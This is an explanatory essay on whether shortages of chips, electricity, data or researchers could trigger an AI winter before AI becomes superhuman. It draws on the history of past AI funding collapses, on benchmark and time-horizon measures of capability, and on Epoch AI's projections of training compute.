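# Could Bottlenecks Cause an AI Winter Before Superhuman AI?

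## What an AI winter is, and what would have to fail

An AI winter is a period of years in which funding for and interest in artificial intelligence (AI) fall sharply. The phrase dates from a panel discussion at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Researchers who had lived through the lean 1970s described a chain reaction, like a nuclear winter, in which pessimism in the field spreads to the press, funders cut their budgets, and serious research ends. The AI industry began to collapse three years later. Most accounts count two winters, from about 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 2000.

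Investment in AI has grown since about 2012. AI companies have improved their systems largely by using more chips, electricity, data and researchers. Any of these could become a bottleneck, meaning an input so scarce and hard to replace that adding more of the others achieves little. Some people expect a bottleneck to stall progress and drive investors away before AI surpasses humans in every area.

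### Winter, slowdown, plateau, ceiling

Talk of AI "hitting a wall" mixes up four outcomes. A winter is a fall in funding and attention, while the other three concern capability. In a slowdown, capability keeps rising, but more slowly. In a plateau, it stops rising for years. A ceiling is a level of capability that AI cannot exceed with any amount of further input. Each outcome can occur without the others.

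The AI winter of 1987 began when the market for computers built specially to run Lisp, then the main language of American AI research, collapsed within a year. Buyers left because ordinary workstations had become good enough to run the same programs. That industry lost its money while the underlying technology was improving.

AI progress could slow without ending the boom. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed models on a single scale of capability and found that the best ones gained about 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. Returning to the earlier rate would cut the pace of progress by about half, but investors were already pouring money into AI when progress was that slow.

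Machine translation shows that a plateau can occur without a winter, at least for a while. The US government funded it generously from 1954, was worried about the lack of progress by 1964, and withdrew only after a damning report in 1966. Today's translation software shows that the researchers of the 1960s had not reached a ceiling. Noughts and crosses does have a ceiling, since a program that never loses cannot get any better at it, but that has not led funders to withdraw. A ceiling on general intelligence might likewise be so far above human level that nobody would notice it for a long time.

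### How a model is made

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, developers feed it trillions of short pieces of text, called tokens, and adjust the parameters so that the network gets better at predicting the next token. As a rule of thumb, this takes six floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) per parameter per token. Doubling the training compute, the computation used to produce the model, therefore requires a bigger network, more text, or more passes through the same text.

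In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developers adjust the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This is easiest when a program can do the grading, for instance by running code against its tests. Reinforcement learning has therefore driven large gains in programming and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

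Running the finished model takes inference compute, and a model often answers better when it uses more of it to reason for longer. Labs also use experimental compute for research runs that never become products. Training, inference and experiments compete for the same chips, so a chip shortage might first lead to high prices or cancelled experiments, while the next model still arrives on time.

Better methods can stand in for computation, up to a point. Ho and colleagues write a model's capability *C* as

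*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *F* is training compute, *k* is the gain in capability from a given multiplication of compute, and *b* is the quality of the recipe, which covers both the algorithms and the data. The same equation can take the form *C* = *k* ln(*F* × e^(*b*/*k*)). The product in brackets is effective compute: training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Data enters it twice, since more text is something to spend compute on and better-chosen text makes a better recipe.

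Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because Meta trained several sizes with one recipe within each generation. Their estimates of *k* averaged 0.168. The recipe term at the frontier rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. Depending on the LLaMA generation used, that yearly factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50. The method assumes that *k* is the same at every scale, which they lacked the data to check.

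Even so, on the central estimate, better recipes alone would add about 0.3 units a year if training compute were frozen, compared with the 0.55 a year that the frontier gained overall. Progress would slow but come nowhere near a plateau. However, researchers find better recipes by running experiments, and a shortage severe enough to freeze training compute would probably limit those experiments too.

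### Two yardsticks

Whether capability has stalled depends on how one measures it. Single benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) stop showing progress within a few years, sometimes months, because the best models get nearly everything right. Two measures are designed to avoid this problem.

One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, which applies the method of Ho and colleagues to continually updated data. Each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, each model has a capability *C*, and the expected score is

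score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Overlap does the stitching: if enough models have taken both of two tests, the fit can tell which is harder, and a new model that skipped the easy test still gets a place on the scale. The 2025 paper fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks; Epoch AI now combines 41. Neither release dates nor compute enter the fit, so the steady rise over time is a finding and not an assumption.

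An ECI value means little by itself, but Epoch AI publishes curves that convert it into expected scores on particular tests. The bigger weakness is that a single number doesn't show where a model is stronger or weaker. Anthropic's Claude models scored higher on a coding benchmark than their general capability predicted and lower on a test of reading images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. The benchmarks also favour mathematics and reasoning, and they often lack realism. Some contain errors that limit the achievable score, so scores can level off even if models are still improving.

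The index also can't be relied on to detect a change in pace quickly. When Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling in the pace of progress, their method usually detected it within two or three months, but it reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. They did not run the same test for slowdowns, though a few disappointing months would presumably be just as easy to mistake for one.

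The other yardstick is the time horizon, from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, paid skilled professionals to do most of them, and took the average time of the successful attempts as each task's length. The shortest take a few seconds or less; one three-second task asks which of four files is a shell script. One of the longer ones, eight hours of work, is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. Models then attempted the same tasks, and the researchers fitted for each model

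probability of success = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*))

where *t* is the task's length, *β* sets how steeply success falls off, and *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. That *h* is the 50% time horizon. At 80% reliability the horizons came out four to six times shorter.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human, and a model usually finishes in a fraction of that time. A model with a two-hour horizon may reliably complete some two-hour tasks and reliably fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of tasks of about that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are also those of people new to the work. When Kwa and colleagues tested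 real fixes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

Time horizon estimates are imprecise at the top of the range. By early 2026 the best models could complete nearly all the tasks in METR's suite, and METR marked estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The trend is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, whereas a systematic timing error could shift individual estimates by a factor of 2.3.

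A change in the doubling time, including a slowdown, may partly reflect which task lengths the models are progressing through. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data and found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

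The two measures largely agree. Ho and colleagues could predict a model's time horizon from its capability score fairly well (R² of 0.85), with each fixed increase in capability multiplying the horizon by a fixed factor. Linear growth on the ECI therefore corresponds to exponential growth in METR's time horizons, so any claim of a slowdown should specify the scale. If horizons began to grow by the same number of hours every month, a chart in hours would show steady progress, while the ECI would show a slowdown.

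How far either measure applies to ordinary work is disputed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures OpenAI and Google gave for their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times too long. A gap this large matters a great deal to a company deciding what to delegate, but it does not by itself show that capability has stopped rising, since a model can perform far below its benchmark level on messy work and still improve at it every quarter.

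### Superhuman at what?

General superhuman capability means performing better than the best human experts across nearly all intellectual work. By December 2026, AI outperforms the best experts in some fields, including parts of mathematics. It is still an open question whether AI will do so in nearly all fields.

The record here is very uneven. METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics resemble those in software, but that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, according to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Nobody can write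 an automatic grader for tasks like these, so it is at least plausible that AI could keep improving in fields where work can be checked automatically and stall elsewhere.

Forecasters often use a narrower threshold in place of general superhuman AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast the arrival of a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. Such a system need not be superhuman at law or diplomacy. It matters for whether a winter happens because it might get around a bottleneck that human researchers could not.

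### The chain of conditions

For bottlenecks to cause an AI winter first, five things would have to happen: an input stops growing, nothing replaces it, capability stalls as a result, funders withdraw, and all of this happens before AI becomes generally superhuman. Someone who gave each of the five a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones had come true, would put the chance of all five at about 8%.

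Evidence about inputs comes from measuring chips, power stations, usable text and investment. Growth in an input can slow without stopping. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is slower than in 2023 but still very fast.

Replacement is harder to observe. Training experiments can show how far better algorithms or machine-written text make up for a shortage, and researchers use growth models to work out what follows if AI takes over the research, a process known as recursive self-improvement. METR provided some direct evidence in late 2026, when it estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI's own contribution. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that this rules out the strongest bottleneck views, on which extra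 research labour achieves little without extra chips. He adds that a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow progress later.

Evidence of a stall in capability would come from how released models have performed over time on both yardsticks, and preferably on messy work too. Arguments about ultimate limits are also relevant, because a ceiling below human level would stop progress even if every input were plentiful.

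How funders behave is a question for history and finance, and it is the part of the chain that least follows a fixed order. If share prices assume rapid progress, a mere slowdown may disappoint investors enough to make them withdraw. They may also leave for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a rise in interest rates. Because money buys all the other inputs, a withdrawal can come first and cause the shortage that was supposed to explain it.

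The remaining condition is timing, and the main evidence on it is forecasts. The winter would have to come before AI becomes generally superhuman, so a chip shortage in 2035 would not count if AI had reached that level in 2030. A five-year plateau that began tomorrow could count, even if progress later resumed at full speed.

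## The historical record of AI winters

Between 1966 and the early 1990s, funders withdrew from AI, or from a branch of it, at least five times. Each time, researchers had promised a great deal and then met a technical obstacle, usually because the method they needed had not been invented. Computers kept getting faster throughout this period. The timing and depth of the cuts also depended on the funders' own concerns.

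The historian Thomas Haigh recognises only one AI winter, beginning in the late 1980s, rather than the usual two (*There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, Communications of the ACM).

### Machine translation

In 1954, researchers at Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated Russian sentences into English. They had picked the 49 sentences themselves, and the program had a vocabulary of 250 words, while a person needs about 8,000 word families to read ordinary text comfortably. Newspapers wrote about a "robot brain". US agencies wanted quick translations of Soviet documents and funded the research for the next decade.

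Progress in machine translation stalled because programs couldn't resolve ambiguity. To translate "bank", a program has to know whether the sentence is about a river or money, and dictionaries and grammar rules don't contain that knowledge. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), a panel of scientists working for the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators. The government had spent about $20 million on the research. It stopped the funding, and most of the research ended as a result.

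The obstacle was real, and overcoming it took statistical methods and later neural networks trained on huge amounts of text. But the committee was also considering value for money. A government that could hire human translators had little reason to keep paying for worse machine translation, however good the technology might become decades later.

### The perceptron dispute

A perceptron is a very simple neural network that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. Frank Rosenblatt developed it in a university laboratory with money from the US Navy, and predicted that it might eventually learn, make decisions and translate languages. In 1969 the prominent AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of such machines. The standard example is that a perceptron can't compute "exclusive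 or", which means outputting yes when exactly one of two inputs is on.

Call the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the threshold *t*. The perceptron has to answer yes when only one input is on, so *w*₁ > *t* and *w*₂ > *t*. It has to answer no when both are off, so *t* cannot be below zero. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t* ≥ *t*, so it wrongly answers yes when both are on. No weights work, so no amount of training or computing power can find them.

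This limit is real, but it applies only to networks with a single layer of units. Researchers already knew that a second layer removes it, but nobody in the 1960s knew how to train one.

Money for neural networks was hard to find for the next fifteen years. Mikel Olazaran, a sociologist of science, argues that the belief that neural networks were a dead end owed much to the success of a rival school, symbolic AI, and not just to the mathematics. Symbolic AI researchers wrote programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and their leaders had built up the institutions and gained a say over resources. The belief lasted. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, cites a leading 1983 textbook that dismissed neural networks in two sentences.

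Some theorists kept working on neural networks after funders abandoned the approach. In the mid-1980s John Hopfield, David Rumelhart and others revived the field, helped by backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers. Neural networks had lacked only one technique needed to make them work, and they now underlie nearly all of AI.

### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

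By the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and the group at Edinburgh was pressing for an expensive American computer. The council's chairman asked Sir James Lighthill, a mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's opinion. Lighthill spent 39 working days on it. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and comments from four researchers.

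Lighthill divided AI research into three areas. In two of them, automation and computer models of the brain, he found some respectable achievements, though fewer than researchers had hoped for. The third was general work on robots, language and common-sense reasoning, which was supposed to join the other two into a single science, and he found it almost entirely disappointing. According to the Royal Society's *brain boxes* (2025), he approved of AI as a tool for factories, psychology and neurology but was far more dismissive of it as a pure science.

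His main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of ways to combine items grows much faster than the number of items. Suppose a program has to find which five facts in its memory together solve a problem. With 100 facts, there are about 75 million groups of five to try. With 1,000 facts, there are about 8 trillion, or 110,000 times as many. In the time a computer takes to search 100 facts, one ten times as fast could search only about 157. Extra speed helps even less with planning ahead. If there are ten options at every step, a tenfold increase in speed lets the program look just one step further.

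Computing power was therefore a poor substitute for better methods. Lighthill wrote that in theorem proving, the combinatorial explosion rapidly cancelled out the advantages of faster machines. Programs did well only when people had supplied them with detailed knowledge of the subject. DENDRAL, which he praised, worked out the structure of chemicals from laboratory readings because its makers had put a great deal of chemistry into it, but it was no use for anything else.

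John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, pointed out in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and cited no specific papers. He also objected that AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. That is a fair complaint about originality, but the researchers had not found a general way around the problem. Lighthill wrongly thought that machine recognition of handwriting looked completely out of reach, but he was right to distrust the researchers who had written to him about machines surpassing human intelligence by 2000.

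The council may have had a rough idea of the verdict it wanted. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, drew on Lighthill's papers to show that the council had given him a preliminary steer. Agar also traces the verdict to Lighthill's lifelong conviction that the best research stays close to practical problems. Haigh goes further and says the council commissioned the report to justify ending funding for one controversial laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. American researchers faced the same combinatorial explosion as British ones, so that problem alone cannot explain why Britain cut funding so severely.

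British funders' loss of confidence lasted almost a decade. Research continued on a smaller scale, mainly at Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex. In a 1982 letter that Agar cites, Lighthill claimed that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish. Large-scale funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey programme, a £350 million government computing effort. The combinatorial explosion was still unsolved, but Japan had announced an ambitious computing project and the British government was afraid of falling behind.

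### The American cuts, and whether the 1970s were a winter

According to Haigh, the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), outspent all other funders of AI combined in the 1960s. MIT and Stanford received most of this money, without competitive review or a commitment to specific results. During the Vietnam War, many people thought the military had too much influence over universities, and Congress ended this arrangement with laws in 1969 and 1973 that restricted the agency to work with a direct military use. The laws applied to all of the agency's research, regardless of AI's progress.

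Disappointment with AI made things worse. In 1971 the agency began a five-year project on speech recognition, hoping for a system that would take spoken orders from a pilot. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built one that understood English only if the words came in a particular order. Officials felt cheated and cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year. The roboticist Hans Moravec told Daniel Crevier, who wrote a history of the field, that some at the agency wanted to teach researchers a lesson by cutting their $2 million-a-year contracts "to almost nothing". Techniques from the Carnegie Mellon work later went into commercial speech recognition, a market worth $4 billion by 2001.

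Haigh doesn't dispute that the big laboratories lost money, but he argues that they were a small part of the field. Membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main American society for computing, was 1,241 in 1973, about twice its level in 1969. By mid-1978, when the winter was supposedly at its worst, it had reached 3,500. The parent society grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so AI's share of its membership was rising. The field's main international conference drew nearly 1,000 people in 1977, and the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books throughout the decade. Haigh suspects that the idea of a first winter comes from the memories of people at a few elite laboratories, who wrote the memoirs and gave the keynote speeches.

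Both accounts can be true because one concerns interest and the other funding. Joining a society costs little, while a laboratory depends on contracts. Haigh has no funding series to compare with the reports of cuts, which concern individual contracts rather than a national total. His membership figures are also of little use for judging Britain, where the damage was more general. Still, if a winter requires both funding and interest to fall, the United States did not have one in the 1970s, because the field grew even as a few famous institutions lost funding.

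### Expert systems and the boom of the 1980s

Lighthill had observed that programs worked when people filled them with knowledge of a narrow subject. In the 1980s an industry based on expert systems grew out of that idea. An expert system contains "if this, then that" rules, which engineers write after interviewing a human expert, and a separate program that chains the rules together to reach a conclusion.

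The most famous expert system was XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to turn customers' orders into working configurations of parts. Its first version had 480 rules. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, though other accounts give $40 million over six years. The reported savings interested other companies, and by 1985 corporations were spending about $1 billion a year on AI.

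Governments joined in, largely out of fear of one another. Japan's Fifth Generation project aimed to build computers that people could talk to in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had pioneered expert systems and co-founded three companies, campaigned to present it as a threat to the American economy. In 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, promising Congress direct military applications, including a self-driving vehicle. According to Haigh, DARPA assumed that computing power was the bottleneck and that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use as soon as hardware improved.

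### The warning of 1984

At the height of this boom, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held the panel discussion that gave AI winters their name. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript. Drew McDermott, a Yale professor, opened by describing a worst case for the next five years, in which the self-driving vehicles fail, Japan gives up, every start-up goes under, the big companies lose interest, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects to get money. He said he did not think this very likely.

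His colleague Roger Schank was more worried and described how it might happen. Exxon, Texas Instruments and other large companies were setting up AI groups, often with staff who had done little more than read a book on the subject. When these groups disappointed, the company presidents would complain to people near the top of the Defense Department, and research money would disappear. Schank called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant", although most retellings make it a link in the chain reaction.

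John McDermott, the creator of XCON, doubted that disappointment leads people to withdraw. He argued that customers who had hoped for a miracle and got a useful tool would simply become better informed. DARPA's Ron Ohlander expected a shake-out among AI companies but thought government funding would hold steady or grow.

Drew McDermott's worst case was close to what followed. Schank's explanation for it, which involved company presidents complaining at the Pentagon, has less support. Haigh attributes DARPA's retreat to disappointing projects and the Reagan administration's budget cuts, and doesn't mention such complaints.

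### The collapse and the long recovery

The market for Lisp machines, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed first, in 1987. Cheap computing destroyed it, so it is an odd precedent for a winter that begins with a chip shortage.

The deeper problem was that expert systems could not learn. They failed badly on cases their developers had not foreseen, and people had to keep rewriting the rules as the world changed. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Few companies could afford that, especially as a shortage of specialists had pushed up wages. People at the time called this the knowledge-engineering bottleneck. It was a bottleneck in the strict sense, because the scarce input was skilled people writing rules by hand, and neither faster machines nor more customers relieved that shortage.

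Doug Lenat's Cyc project tried to overcome the knowledge bottleneck by writing down everyday knowledge until the system knew enough to read and learn the rest for itself. Lenat estimated that the writing would take 2,000 person-years, and according to Haigh, an industrial consortium gave him 400 researchers and more than $500 million. Cyc now holds about 30 million rules but never became able to learn the rest for itself.

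The expert-system industry failed even though its products were useful. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, notes that expert systems often automated only a small part of a professional's job. A program that diagnosed diseases did little for doctors, who spend most of their time on other things. Companies that sold expert-system software without any knowledge in it also found that customers wanted the knowledge included. Like expert systems, relational databases began in university and corporate laboratories and reached the market through start-ups. But companies could run them without hiring a team of rare specialists, and the database maker Oracle became one of the world's most successful businesses.

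DARPA gave up on its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and stopped new spending on AI under Strategic Computing the next year. Better hardware had not made the old methods work. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, the programme's historians, wrote that the agency's leaders chose to "sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet" and turn to high-performance computing. The decision looks less wise given what the research produced. A DARPA-funded planning system reportedly saved billions of dollars in the 1991 Gulf War, enough to repay all the agency's spending on AI. The vehicle work at Carnegie Mellon became a foundation for later self-driving cars. Japan's project ended in the 1990s without reaching its original goals.

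Research continued under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition, and much of it was productive. An IBM computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. Banks and telephone companies used the techniques to detect fraud, and ordinary databases incorporated rules like those in expert systems. In South Korea, AI funding rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

How long the winter lasted depends on which of these one counts. Senator dates its end to the mid-1990s and many accounts put it at 2000, while Haigh describes a slump of two decades. By 2010, books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak, and mentions were still becoming less frequent.

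The recovery came through neural networks, which achieved a breakthrough in image recognition in 2012. Training methods from the 1980s became far more powerful with graphics chips and the vast amount of data on the internet. A shortage of computing power and data had therefore held back neural networks during the winter, but it had not caused the winter. Investors had left because of the failures of expert systems, which faster chips could not have fixed.

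### What so few cases can support

If winters begin at random at a constant rate, two in the 70 years since the field's founding workshop in 1956 would imply about a 25% chance of another beginning in any given decade. But with only two cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 64%. On Haigh's count of one winter, the estimate is 13%, and the interval runs from under 1% to 55%. These estimates rule out little except that winters are impossible or that one is always imminent.

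Counting all five withdrawals would narrow the range, but the withdrawals were not independent. Lighthill cited ALPAC's findings on translation as evidence against AI in general. The same agency funded most of the American work in both the 1960s and the 1980s. Japan's project helped prompt both the British and the American spending of 1983, so the booms of that decade had a common cause.

The cases do show that funding decisions don't always follow technical obstacles. Critics of neural networks stretched a real limit into a case for abandoning the whole approach. Congress restricted ARPA for reasons unrelated to whether AI worked. In Britain, funding returned while the obstacle remained. Even these few cases include counterexamples to inferring a technical plateau from a fall in funding, or a fall in funding from a plateau.

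### Then and now

The present boom is much larger than that of the 1980s. Senator compares the $1 billion of 1985 with corporate AI investment of more than $252 billion in 2024. Even after inflation, that is more than 80 times as much. He also counted nine papers with "expert" in the title at the leading American AI conference in 1982, and 264 about large language models at the same conference in 2025, up from two in 2023.

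AI also has far more customers now. In the 1970s researchers had almost nothing to sell, so they had to persuade a few officials that a great success was near, and a policy change in Washington could end a laboratory's funding. By 2024, 78% of organisations were using AI for at least one function. Specialised hardware used to come from small firms such as Symbolics, which sold mainly to research laboratories, but now it comes from Nvidia and other large companies. Large companies can survive a disappointing year or two better than a start-up could, though a few of them make decisions that affect the whole field, much as ARPA did.

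Some of the old warning signs are back. Senator cites an MIT finding that 95% of companies' generative AI trials were failing, which recalls the corporate AI groups that worried Schank. That figure predates the systems of 2026, and trials may fail because of poor management as well as poor models.

The biggest difference is in how the technology improves. Adding rules to an expert system made it harder to maintain, and adding computing power to a 1970s search program gained very little. Language models have so far improved fairly predictably with more computation and data, so the failure behind the earlier downturns, a method that stopped improving with extra effort, has not yet recurred. But improving this way requires enormous and growing supplies of chips, power, text and money, which the old systems never depended on.

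A crash in funding also doesn't have to interrupt the technology for long. Senator expects the present boom to end in disillusionment, in a gentle deflation as people learn what AI is good for, or in a transformation that justifies the excitement. He puts the internet in the last group, even though its boom of the late 1990s ended badly for many investors.

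## Measurements of chips, memory and electric power

To find out whether AI could run short of a physical input, researchers estimate how much of it exists, how fast producers can add more, and how much a single AI company could get. They then use these estimates to calculate the largest training run each input would allow. The input that allows the smallest run is the first to limit training.

In August 2024, Epoch AI published a detailed study of whether training compute for the largest models, then growing about 4-fold a year, could physically continue to grow at that rate until 2030, leaving aside whether anyone would pay for it. Epoch concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by then. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and about the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

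| Limit | Supply expected by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 to 45 gigawatts for one developer, spread over several US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Two to nine months of training time | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

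A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip when the study came out. The range for data is the widest, largely because nobody knows how well images and video can substitute for text.

Epoch AI expected electric power to be the first constraint. Its calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Power would then need to rise only about 200-fold, to 6 gigawatts.

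On the supply side, they projected that American data centres would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, and that uses other than AI would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the biggest company had a third of that 30 GW and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run would have 8 GW, which is enough with little to spare.

### Why more chips can't always speed up training

Latency is the delay before a result is ready for the next step. It limits training because some steps have to wait for others, no matter how many chips a company owns.

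Developers divide the training data into batches. Chips can work on a whole batch at once, but they have to finish it and update the model's parameters before starting the next. Bigger batches mean fewer updates, though beyond a certain size the extra data in each batch improves the model very little.

Each batch of data passes through the network's layers one after another, then back again to work out how to adjust the parameters. Each layer requires four large multiplications in sequence in each direction, or eight in total. Epoch AI put the minimum time for one multiplication at 4.5 microseconds, plus 9.2 microseconds for eight chips to share the results, which makes 13.7 microseconds. Eight multiplications therefore take about 110 microseconds per layer, and Epoch AI used 120.

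By a common rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 700 trillion parameters needs 14 quadrillion tokens of data. That is 233 million batches of 60 million tokens each. To finish in nine months, the chips must process each batch in a tenth of a second, which is enough time for about 840 layers. Epoch AI assumed that the number of layers doubles when the parameters grow eightfold, and on that assumption 700 trillion parameters is the most that can be trained in nine months. The run would take 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

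In practice the chips would sit in many servers, which take longer to exchange results. This raises the minimum time to around 400 microseconds per layer and cuts the largest run to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If larger models can use larger batches, the limit rises about tenfold. Epoch AI's final range for the limit is 15 to 500 times the run it forecast for 2030, so latency is very unlikely to stop progress this decade. After that, engineers could raise the limit by connecting the chips differently or designing models with fewer layers.

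If developers spread one training run over several sites to get enough electricity, the distance between sites also adds a delay. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to travel around an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, and each update needs two trips around the loop. A 300-day run could still make about 240 million updates, enough for 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

### How the forecast has held up

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training compute would have to grow about 3-fold a year from there to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. It has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020. Labs now disclose little about their training runs, so larger ones may already have taken place.

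The 2024 study's power projection, that the United States would go from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to 30 GW in 2030, was too low. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, AI data centres worldwide reached about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the American share of AI computing power since 2022 at 72%, and if power divides in the same way, the United States had about 22 GW. On this rough comparison, 70% of the increase projected over seven years happened in the first two.

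Individual sites are also ahead of the study's forecast. The study projected campuses of 1 to 5 GW by 2030, and Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has already reached about 1.1 GW. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, power would grow from 1.1 GW to 5 GW in under two years.

Chip production is also on course. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one lab can get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply must reach about 100 million. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, including around 13 million in 2025 alone. If annual sales keep growing 2.5-fold, the total will pass 100 million during 2027.

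Epoch AI was less successful at predicting which input would be scarcest. It ranked power as a tighter constraint than chips and expected TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, to have enough wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made). By 2026, wafers were one of the industry's tightest constraints.

### From wafer to finished chip

An AI chip combines parts from several factories. TSMC makes the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that feed data to the logic quickly. TSMC then joins the two in a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which sets them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them.

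Epoch AI estimated what share of the world's advanced logic, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging went to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips. It worked out each designer's chip production from company accounts, multiplied that by the silicon, memory and packaging in each chip, and divided the results by world output. It also adjusted for production time, since factories make the logic about 16 weeks before a chip ships and package it about eight weeks before. In 2025 the four designers used over 90% of CoWoS packaging and HBM, but only about 12% of advanced logic output.

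These shares show where AI companies could expand by taking supply from other industries. A chip designer who wanted more logic dies could outbid a phone maker for them. Companies outside AI had little packaging capacity or HBM to give up, so getting more of either required new production lines.

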